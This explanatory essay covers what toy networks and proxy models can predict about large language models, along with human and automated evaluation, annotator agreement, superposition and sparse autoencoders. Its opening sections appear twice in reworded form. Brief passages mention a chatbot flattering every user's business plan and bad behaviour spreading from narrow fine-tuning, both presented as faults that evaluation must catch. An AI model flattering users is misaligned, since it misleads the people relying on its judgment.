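# What toy networks can and cannot predict about large language models, and what human evaluation adds

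## Small networks, large models and two ways of checking a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building one costs so much that researchers can rarely change one thing, run it again and compare the results. So they do much of their experimenting on small networks, some with only a hundred or so adjustable numbers, and apply the conclusions to models with billions. Some of these predictions turn out to be right and some don't. One way to check a prediction is to look for the same effect in a larger model. If the prediction concerns the quality of a model's writing, another way is to have a person or a program grade the writing. People who know the subject can catch faults that a computed score doesn't reflect, though they also miss things.

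### What a language model is made of

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between the lists, so the list for "it" can take in information from the list for the noun it refers to. A small network then updates each list separately. The model uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the length of the lists is its width.

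Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an opinion piece about small models in neuroscience, illustrates the growth in network size with LeNet, an image network from 1998 with 60,000 parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 of 2024, which has 70 billion.

Pre-training sets the parameters, starting from random values. The model goes through an enormous amount of text predicting each next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, trained 64 models this way, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One run at that size, on a trillion tokens, took about 40,000 hours of Nvidia H200 processor time and cost roughly $100,000. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, since modern systems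 regularly have hundreds of billions of parameters, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller and more specific collection of text, such as questions with good answers. For some research questions, it is a poor stand-in for pre-training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives privacy as an example. Researchers who want to know whether a model leaks its training data often fine-tune it on that data for several passes, but pre-training usually uses each text only once, and the model soon forgets much of the text from early in training. These experiments therefore tend to overestimate the leak.

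### Toy networks and proxy models

A toy network is a small network that researchers train on artificial data with a known structure to isolate one phenomenon. The one in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compresses 20 numbers into 5 and is trained to reconstruct the original 20. It has about 120 parameters and processes no language. Toy networks can be much larger. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained transformers of under 100 million parameters on invented puzzles, each meant to exercise a single skill. In one puzzle, the network reads a list of arrows between made-up names and must output the name reached by following up to 16 arrows from a given name, without writing out the intermediate steps.

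A proxy model is a scaled-down version of the target model, the one the researcher cares about. It uses the same kind of data, the same objective and the same architecture, but is trained with much less computation, often orders of magnitude less.

Proxy models and toy networks mislead for different reasons. A proxy model misleads when the effect depends on size. The effect may shrink as models grow, or it may appear only above a certain size, so that smaller proxies can't show it. A toy network can mislead at any size, because its artificial data may lack whatever shapes the target model's behaviour, or because the target model may handle the same task by another mechanism. More computation helps with proxies, since training several of increasing size may reveal a trend. It helps much less with a toy network, because a network trained to rebuild 20 numbers has the same data and task even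 with a billion parameters.

Proxies are not always the better guide. In Allen-Zhu's puzzles, transformers did better with a "Canon layer", an addition that takes little compute and mixes each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. It at least doubled the length of the chains a transformer could follow. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, which is about what a university can afford, the benefit was mostly lost in the noise. The 64 larger runs then confirmed the puzzle results. Allen-Zhu compared transformers with and without Canon layers in four settings, at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens. In each setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks.

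That counts in favor of toy networks, within limits. The ranking of designs carried over, but the size of the advantage did not in any obvious way. The chains doubled in the puzzles, while the benchmark average rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The same researcher also built the puzzles, made the predictions and ran the large test. And a design that helps at 8 billion parameters might not help at 800 billion.

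### The case for toy networks

Researchers value toy networks mostly because they know the right answer in advance. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, can be measured exactly in a toy network but not in a real model, because the measurement requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a real model. Knowing the answer also lets researchers test their methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a method for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms and tries it on a toy network for which researchers know beforehand what the mechanisms should be. If the result were different, they would know the method was at fault, a conclusion they couldn't draw with a large model.

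The Transmitter's piece goes further, arguing that if a method of analysis fails on a toy network, it is hard to see why the problem would go away at scale. It cites work on a network with a single hidden neuron, in which researchers showed that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives a wrong picture of how the network functions. They proposed silencing combinations instead, and later applied the idea to a model with 56 billion parameters. The argument seems right to me for failures.

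## Small networks, large models and two ways of checking a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Building one costs so much that researchers can rarely change one thing, build it again and compare the results. So they do much of their experimenting on small networks, some with only a hundred or so adjustable numbers, and use the results to predict how models with billions will behave. Some of these predictions are right and some are wrong, and researchers can check them in two ways. One is to look for the same effect in a larger model. The other, for predictions about the quality of a model's writing, is to have people or software grade the writing. People who know the subject can catch faults that a computed score doesn't reflect, though they also miss some.

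### What a language model is made of

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between the lists, so the list for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then processes each list separately. The model uses the final lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the length of the lists is its width.

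Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. LeNet, an image network from 1998, had 60,000 parameters, and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, has 70 billion, according to *Not playing around*, an opinion piece in The Transmitter about small models in neuroscience.

Pre-training sets the parameters, starting from random values. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, trained 64 models from scratch, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One run at that size, on a trillion tokens, took about 40,000 hours of Nvidia H200 processor time and cost roughly $100,000. Modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions of parameters, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will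 Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pre-trained model on a much smaller and more specific collection of text, such as questions with good answers. For some questions, treating it as a small version of pre-training is a mistake. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of privacy. Researchers testing whether a model leaks its training data often fine-tune it on that data for several passes. In pre-training, a text may appear only once, and the model typically soon forgets texts from early in training. These experiments therefore tend to overestimate how much a model leaks from its pre-training data.

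### Toy networks and proxy models

A toy network is a small network that a researcher trains on artificial data with a known structure in order to isolate one phenomenon. One example in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compresses 20 numbers into 5 and is trained to reconstruct the original 20. It has about 120 parameters, and its training data contains no language. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, trained much larger toy networks, transformers of under 100 million parameters, on invented puzzles that were each meant to exercise a single skill. In one puzzle, the network receives a list of arrows between made-up names and must output the name that lies up to 16 arrows on from a given one, without generating the intermediate steps.

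A proxy model is a scaled-down version of the model the researcher cares about, called the target model. It has the same architecture and is trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, but uses much less computation, often orders of magnitude less.

Proxy models and toy networks mislead for different reasons. A proxy model misleads when an effect depends on size in a way nobody anticipated. The effect may shrink as models grow, or it may begin only above some threshold, in which case no proxy below that threshold can show it. A toy network can mislead at any size, because its artificial data may lack whatever shapes the target model's behaviour, or because the target model may handle the same task by another mechanism. More computation helps with proxies, since training several of increasing size may reveal a trend. It helps much less with a toy network, because one trained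 to rebuild 20 numbers still does only that task when it has a billion parameters.

Proxies are not always the better guide. Allen-Zhu used puzzles to test the "Canon layer", an addition to the transformer that needs little compute and mixes each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. In the puzzles it at least doubled the length of the chains a transformer could follow. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, a common size for academic studies, the benefit was mostly indistinguishable from noise. The benefit was clear in larger runs. In all four settings Allen-Zhu compared, at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens, the worst transformer run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks.

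That is evidence in favor of toy networks, within limits. The ranking of designs carried over to the large model, but the size of the advantage did not in any obvious way. The chains doubled in the puzzles, while the benchmark average rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The recipe also changed how the model encodes word order, so the gain can be attributed only to the combination of changes. The same researcher built the puzzles, made the predictions and ran the large-scale test.

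### The case for toy networks

Researchers value toy networks mostly because they know the right answer in advance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, can be measured exactly in a toy network but not in a real model, because the measurement requires a list of the true features. Knowing the answer also lets researchers test their methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests a method for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms on a toy network whose mechanisms are known beforehand. If the method found different mechanisms, researchers would know it was wrong, but they couldn't check its results this way on a large model.

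The Transmitter's piece also argues that if a method of analysis fails on a toy network, it is hard to imagine why the problem would vanish at scale. It cites work on a network with a single hidden neuron, in which researchers showed that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how the network functions. They proposed silencing combinations instead, and later applied the idea to a model with 56 billion parameters. The argument is convincing when a method fails on a toy network, but succeeding on one is much easier than succeeding on a large model.

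Toy data also lets a researcher vary one property at a time. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies how bad behaviour spreads from narrow fine-tuning to unrelated situations. It uses an artificial dataset that lets the researchers control the similarity of the tasks, their difficulty and the model's whole training history. They do not offer the dataset as a replacement for natural language, and they report the same qualitative pattern in both. Webb and Ramapuram (2026) describe the corresponding problem with a large model in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*. When OpenAI's GPT-5 completes programs in a small language they invented, it brings unknown habits from its training, so an experimenter can't be sure what is new to it. Their own small models scored 100% on a simple arithmetic task in that language,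 against 95% for GPT-5. The comparison is uneven because they trained the small models for the task, but they do know exactly what those models had seen.

Allen-Zhu estimates that a puzzle run takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation than one of the large runs, so the computation used for the 64 models would have been enough for somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 puzzle runs. With that many runs, it is easy to find out whether a result was luck.

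Small networks are easier to trace because they have fewer interacting parts. Simon and colleagues stress that anyone with access can record every parameter and intermediate value during training, even in a large network. But a large network has too many interacting parts for people to follow. With 120 parameters, a researcher can examine and plot all of them and follow one input from start to finish.

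*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, to the white mice of biology, and assumes that results "can be easily transferred to most LLMs" because the architecture is the same. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support easy transfer. Biologists can intervene on mice under controlled conditions, yet many treatments that cure mice do nothing for people. The paper also concedes that far more powerful models could master the experiment's unnatural languages through memory alone, which would make the findings less clear. That possibility is a reason to expect the result to change with model size.

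A more modest version of the case still holds. Simon and colleagues grant that the networks theorists currently understand are primitive compared with a language model, and that working up to one will take considerable time. In the near term, they hope partial understanding will be useful by itself, for instance for working out how to adjust training settings as a network gets wider.

### What changes in a large model

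The data changes most. Natural text mixes many skills together and may contain few examples of any particular one. In the arrow puzzle, a transformer with Canon layers quickly became near-perfect because its training data consisted of such puzzles. Allen-Zhu then gave the models trained on real text about the simplest question of this sort. The question gives the birth years of three people, then names three more and tells the model whose birth year each of them shares. The model has to work out the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, every other model scored within five points of guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the transformers' advantage. The near-perfect puzzle result did not carry over because the puzzles measure how readily a design learns a skill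 from examples, and web text had supplied too few.

The training objective can differ too. The network that rebuilds 20 numbers is trained to minimise squared error, and its designers choose how much each number counts towards that error. A language model is trained to assign high probability to the next token, so the importance of a feature depends on how much it helps with that prediction rather than on a value set by hand.

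Width and depth affect more than a network's capacity. The Transmitter's piece acknowledges that some phenomena need many layers, such as the progression in image networks from edges to shapes to whole objects. A network with one hidden layer has too few layers to show that progression.

Tuning is easier to overlook. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and under standard settings the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider. An experimenter who uses one rate for both sizes may be comparing a well-tuned small network with a badly tuned large one. Settings can also change how a network learns. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a simpler one. Multiplying the 200-neuron network's output by 0.1 makes its weights grow and line up with the simpler network's features. Multiplying it by 30 leaves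 the weights almost unchanged, though the error still falls. A toy network that learns in one of these ways is a poor guide to a target model that learns in the other.

Finally, few people use a model straight from pre-training. Developers first fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying text to imitate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from such post-training. Allen-Zhu deliberately tested models before this stage to keep its effects out of the comparison, so the result may not hold for the assistants that people talk to.

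### Metrics, judges and people

All of these comparisons need a way to score a model. An automated metric computes the score without a person, such as by counting correct multiple-choice answers or measuring how closely a translation matches a reference. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another use for these judges, which is picking the most accurate and educational examples out of machine-written training data. A fault that the judge doesn't detect may then end up in the next model. In human annotation, people label, mark or rate the outputs under written instructions.

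The choice of evaluation method hardly matters for obvious faults, but it matters for subtle faults in fluent output, which show only to somebody with the right knowledge, on close reading, or across many outputs. For example, a well-written company history might give the founding year as 1987 when it was 1978. One wrong number barely changes a word-matching score, and a judge with the same gap in its knowledge will approve the text. An answer about ibuprofen might contain only true sentences, including the correct dose, but leave out the warning for people with stomach ulcers. A translation might keep the content intact but turn a polite request into something closer to a demand. A chatbot's praise for a user's business plan might look like ordinary friendliness until someone reads 200 such replies and finds no objection to any plan.

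Human annotators can miss these problems. One without medical training will probably miss the ulcer warning, a tired one will miss the change of tone, and one who sees a single reply at a time cannot spot the pattern of praise. A program that tallied objections across all 200 replies would find it immediately.

### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues borrow from the social sciences a way of sorting what can go wrong between an experiment and its conclusion.

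Statistical validity is whether an estimate is reliable given how little data is behind it. Allen-Zhu found that changing the random initialization or the order of the data could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. If a new design wins by 2% in a single run, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the supposed cause produced the effect. For example, newer model families need much less computation than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. This could be due to their architecture, or to developers tuning their training data towards the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Architecture and training data changed over the same years, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

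A genuine effect has external validity if it also holds outside the setting of the experiment, above all in a larger model. Allen-Zhu cites a study of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, in which newer optimizers' speed advantage over a well-tuned older one shrank as models grew. According to König and colleagues, experiments on proxies alone can never establish that a result will transfer, so the larger model has to be tested too.

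Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A popular test of retrieval hides an odd sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text and asks for the number. With 500 tokens of text, all 24 model configurations in Allen-Zhu's comparison scored at least 99.4%. When the same models had to find a birth year stated in one of five ordinary sentences, amid the same amount of text, transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory scored as low as 72.5%. Unlike the birth year, the magic number stands out from the surrounding text, so a near-perfect score on the popular test can overstate how well a model retrieves ordinary information.

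Proxy models mainly raise doubts about external validity. Toy networks also raise doubts about construct validity, because a puzzle about arrows stands in for reasoning. Human annotation mainly helps with construct validity, by checking whether a score meant to measure quality does so.

### Agreement beyond chance

Human labels are measurements too, and people often check them by having two annotators label the same outputs. Raw agreement is a poor summary when faults are rare. Suppose annotators A and B read the same 100 outputs and each flag 5 as faulty, but only one output is flagged by both.

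| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A does not flag | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 outputs, which sounds excellent. But 91 of those are outputs that neither flagged, and two people who flagged 5 outputs each at random would also agree on nearly everything. The chance that both flag a given output is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Together that makes 0.905. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

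$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.16 fits the table, where both annotators flagged only one of the nine outputs that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged half of the outputs, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

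The problem gets worse as models improve, because the rarer a fault is, the more agreement we should expect by chance. Hallucinations, in which a model states something false as fact, have become less common, according to the press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

When there are more than two annotators, or when labels are missing or ratings are graded, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.16.

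Kappa can be low because the instructions are vague, because one annotator is careless, or because one is a physician who sees what the other can't. The value alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and in the last one the disagreement is the most useful thing in the data. Two annotators with the same blind spot can have a high kappa and both be wrong. With so few flags, a single output can also change the value a lot. If the annotators still flagged five outputs each but had one more in common, kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.37, so a study of rare faults needs far more than a hundred outputs.

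## Superposition: how a tiny autoencoder's geometry compares with real language models

Anthropic's researchers built the toy network that compresses 20 numbers into 5 to study why many neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. A network would be easier to understand if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as text in French, but such neurons seem to be rare. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that this space can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, and that a single neuron may then respond to several of them.

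### The network and its loss

The network is an autoencoder, which means that its target output is its own input. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again. The network then adds a bias $b$ to each output and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

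$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. When only feature $i$ is active, output $j$ receives $x_i$ times the dot product $W_j \cdot W_i$ before the bias. The dot product is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, feature $i$ leaks into output $j$, which is called interference.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

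$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In the 20-feature network, each feature is 30% less important than the one before. This imitates real models, where some features improve predictions far more than others.

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. For a linear network the loss behaves roughly like this:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

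The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. A linear network does best by giving the $m$ most important features perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. If an active feature pushes an inactive feature's output below zero, the ReLU sets that output to zero, which is the correct value.

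The smallest example of superposition has two features and one dimension. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the dimension stores the first feature minus the second. A positive value means that the first feature is active, and a negative value means that the second is. This scheme fails only when both features are active and cancel out, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always outputting zero for the second gives an error of $p$. At $p = 0.1$, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for storing one feature. Sharing gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

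### Five features in two dimensions

With five features, two dimensions and inputs that are rarely zero, the trained network represents the two most important features and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

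In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If the vectors have length 1, their dot products are the cosines of these angles, 0.31 and −0.81. The table traces an input in which feature 1 equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
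| ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Bias of −0.31, then ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer vectors, bias of −0.45, then ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the two negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the 0.31s but also cuts the true signal to 0.69. Lengthening the vectors restores the signal but also increases the interference, so the bias has to grow too. If the squared length is $a$, the bias must be $-0.31a$, which leaves a signal of $a - 0.31a = 0.69a$. That equals 1 when $a$ is about 1.45, so the vectors must be about 20% longer and the bias about −0.45.

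The repair is exact only for a feature at full strength. If feature 1 has the value 0.5, the output is about 0.28. A bias large enough to remove all the interference therefore damages weak signals, and the trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* have only a slight negative bias.

Reconstruction is worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 both equal 1, the network in the last row of the table outputs 0 for both of them and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent. This matters less when features are sparser. If each of the five features is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

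### A test on open language models

If language models store features in this way, a wider model should have less interference between features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) turned this idea into a prediction about loss, which measures how little probability a language model gave to the real next token. Loss falls predictably as models grow, and developers use this pattern to plan large training runs, but researchers disagree about its cause.

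Their toy network is close to the 2022 one. It has up to 10,240 features, which occur at different rates, and 8 to 1,024 dimensions in the largest experiment. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step. Ordinary weight decay produced weak superposition, while a reversed version that pushed each feature's vector towards length 1 produced strong superposition.

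Under weak superposition, the network stores roughly the $m$ most frequent features cleanly and ignores the others. The loss then depends on how often the ignored features occur. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. Summing the frequencies of the ignored features then gives a loss proportional to $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

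Under strong superposition every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps between directions. In a network of width $m$, the squared components of a unit vector along $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average $1/m$. Two unrelated directions therefore have a squared overlap of about $1/m$. Because the loss is a squared error, it should fall in the same proportion, so doubling the width should halve it. The toy networks had exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 under three very different frequency patterns, close to the predicted 1. The rule no longer holds when a few features dominate, and the exponent rises to roughly $2(\alpha - 1)$ once $\alpha$ is above about 1.5.

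Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix of the model, which has one row per token. They measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \text{constant}$$

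with the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ for every model and a separate constant for each pairing of a model family with a text collection. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

The geometric checks on the language models are weaker evidence than they look. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the models have only a few thousand dimensions, so the rows of the final matrix have to overlap. Their mean squared overlap falls roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, but so would that of random vectors. The measurements were also so noisy that the researchers didn't fit a line to them.

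The loss exponent is more informative. Token frequencies in the test data fall with an $\alpha$ close to 1, so weak superposition predicts an exponent near zero and hardly any benefit from width. The measured exponent is 0.91, close to the 1 that strong superposition predicts. But this distinguishes strong from weak superposition only if tokens are the right features. A language model presumably also represents concepts that span many tokens, and if their frequencies fell with an $\alpha$ of about 1.9, weak superposition would predict 0.91 as well.

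The toy network has no transformer layers, and in these families the wider models are usually deeper too, so the fit can't separate the benefit of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues argue that developers roughly balance the two, so the loss from the layers should shrink at a similar rate. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers seem to add layers rather than width. Shi and colleagues conclude that the matching exponents do not establish the mechanism, and that a better test would check whether interference predicts how loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics.

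The toy network also doesn't fully explain why superposition is strong in language models. The researchers had to reverse weight decay to get strong superposition in the toy network, while language models reach it without that change. They suggest that the loss function used for language models may be responsible, but they did not study the question. Their theory mainly predicts how loss should scale once superposition is strong.

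### Features that occur together

In the scaling test's toy network, and in most of the 2022 experiments, the features are independent, so the presence of one doesn't change the probability of another. Words are correlated, however. For example, a passage that contains "Christmas" is more likely than most to contain "December".

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already studied correlated features, using small groups of features that always occur together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, training put the partners at right angles, where they could not interfere. With three pairs, there was no room for that, and the partners ended up side by side, so correlated features overlapped positively when they had to overlap. When the inputs became less sparse, the partners merged into one direction, and the network kept their combined signal but lost the difference between them. Features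 that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial groups with the correlations of real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. The autoencoder is the same as before. The features are the words, so the researchers still know every true feature, but the words now occur together as they do in Wikipedia.

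In the pentagon, a leak from a neighbouring feature is an error, but when two features tend to occur together, a leak from one is evidence that the other is present. The researchers call this constructive interference. For example, "December" adds to the output for "Christmas", which helps when both words appear. If a passage lists all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

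The effect is strong for the word "Beatles", for example. The network reconstructs it very poorly when it is the only input, but on real passages the network accounts for more than half of the variation in whether the word appears. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU still keep the output for "Beatles" low when the related words appear without it.

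Constructive interference also requires smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs vectors of length about 1 for all its features, so with 10,000 words the squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network with 1,000 dimensions that relies on the shared patterns in the text needs a total of only about 1,000. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the second solution. In the experiments, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names, when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay.

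January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle that reflected this pattern. Other researchers had found both clusters of related features and circles of months in real language models. The idea that directions simply spread out to avoid one another doesn't explain either arrangement.

Prieto and colleagues add a richer pattern of correlation to the 2022 experiments and explain when overlap helps. They point out that the pairs in those experiments had no small set of broad patterns behind them, so compression forced the partners in each pair onto the same point. Text does have such patterns, and related words can share them while keeping separate positions.

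However, they trained no language model. Their evidence for language models is that the geometry looks similar, and a circle can have another cause. A network trained to add numbers on a clock face forms circles although no two inputs are correlated, because it uses sines and cosines to do the sum. In a second experiment, they trained a network to answer questions such as whether Seattle lies north-west of Denver, and it developed a map of American cities, again without correlated inputs. A circle of months inside a language model could come from the statistics of text, from a calculation the model performs on dates, or from both.

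### What depended on independence

A network can store more features than it has dimensions even when the features are not independent. In a bag-of-words network with 800 dimensions, about 4,600 words met the researchers' threshold for recoverability, or nearly six per dimension. The ReLU also still acts as a filter. Recovering 4,073 of those words took a non-linear step, and a linear calculation could recover only the 522 most frequent.

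The regular shapes are more fragile. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that networks with 400 equally important, independent features arranged them in opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers thought the pattern might be "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their network. The effects of small changes support this suspicion. When one of five features occurred about 2.5 times less often than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Shi and colleagues describe a related toy network with a different loss that favours one large block of shared features instead of the original's several small shapes.

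Correlated features can still form the shapes seen in the 2022 paper. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in the opposite pairs from that paper, and with 12, each feature had its own direction. The geometry depends on both the data and how much the network has to compress it, and nobody has a complete theory of which arrangement a network will learn.

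The $1/m$ scaling rule assumes that directions are spread evenly, which isn't true when they form clusters. Averaging over all pairs of tokens may hide the clusters, since most pairs in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens are largely unrelated. A model can therefore have clusters and still show a rough $1/m$ average.

There is less evidence for a further idea from 2022, that networks also compute with overlapping features instead of just storing them. The original evidence was a toy network that calculated absolute values with shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a later example, in which 50 neurons seemed to apply a ReLU separately to 100 features, and a follow-up that traced the result to an accidental mixing of the features in the set-up. Without the mixing, a network trained with squared error handled only half the features. It shared neurons among all of them only after the researchers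 switched to a loss that punishes large errors more heavily. Language models are not trained with either loss.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a language model, a researcher sees only the compressed numbers and has to work back to the features. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for this. Researchers record the numbers at one layer of the model over a large amount of text. They then train a second network to turn each recorded list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original from it. Each entry in the longer list, called a latent, has a direction, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature of the model. The method relies on the same main assumption as the toy network, that a layer's numbers are a sum of a few active directions out of many.

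Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to frontier language models and found latents that match recognisable concepts. Researchers using this method have also found the clusters of related features that the simplest version of superposition doesn't predict. According to Shi and colleagues, features recovered from trained networks help in some settings to detect a concept inside a model and to steer or edit the model's behaviour.

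Sparse autoencoders have not produced a dependable list of the features a model uses. Researchers often score them by how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, or by how the output changes when they push the model along the latent's direction. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own features.

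A sparse autoencoder can also score well while splitting one feature among several latents, or while merging correlated features into one latent. If two features always occur together and at the same strength, a single latent that points along their sum reconstructs the activations as well as two separate latents would. The merged version uses one active latent instead of two, so the training objective favours it. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show which description is right. Mathematical results guarantee recovery of the true features under certain assumptions, but in some of the cases theorists have analysed, even the best possible sparse autoencoder finds them only when they are extremely sparse. These proofs cover specific models of the data and don't show that every sparse autoencoder fails.

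Even a correctly identified feature may not affect the model's behaviour. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Studies have also found that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, which does not fit the one-direction-per-feature scheme.

Prieto and colleagues propose their bag-of-words network as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, because a researcher can compare the latents with the full list of 10,000 words.

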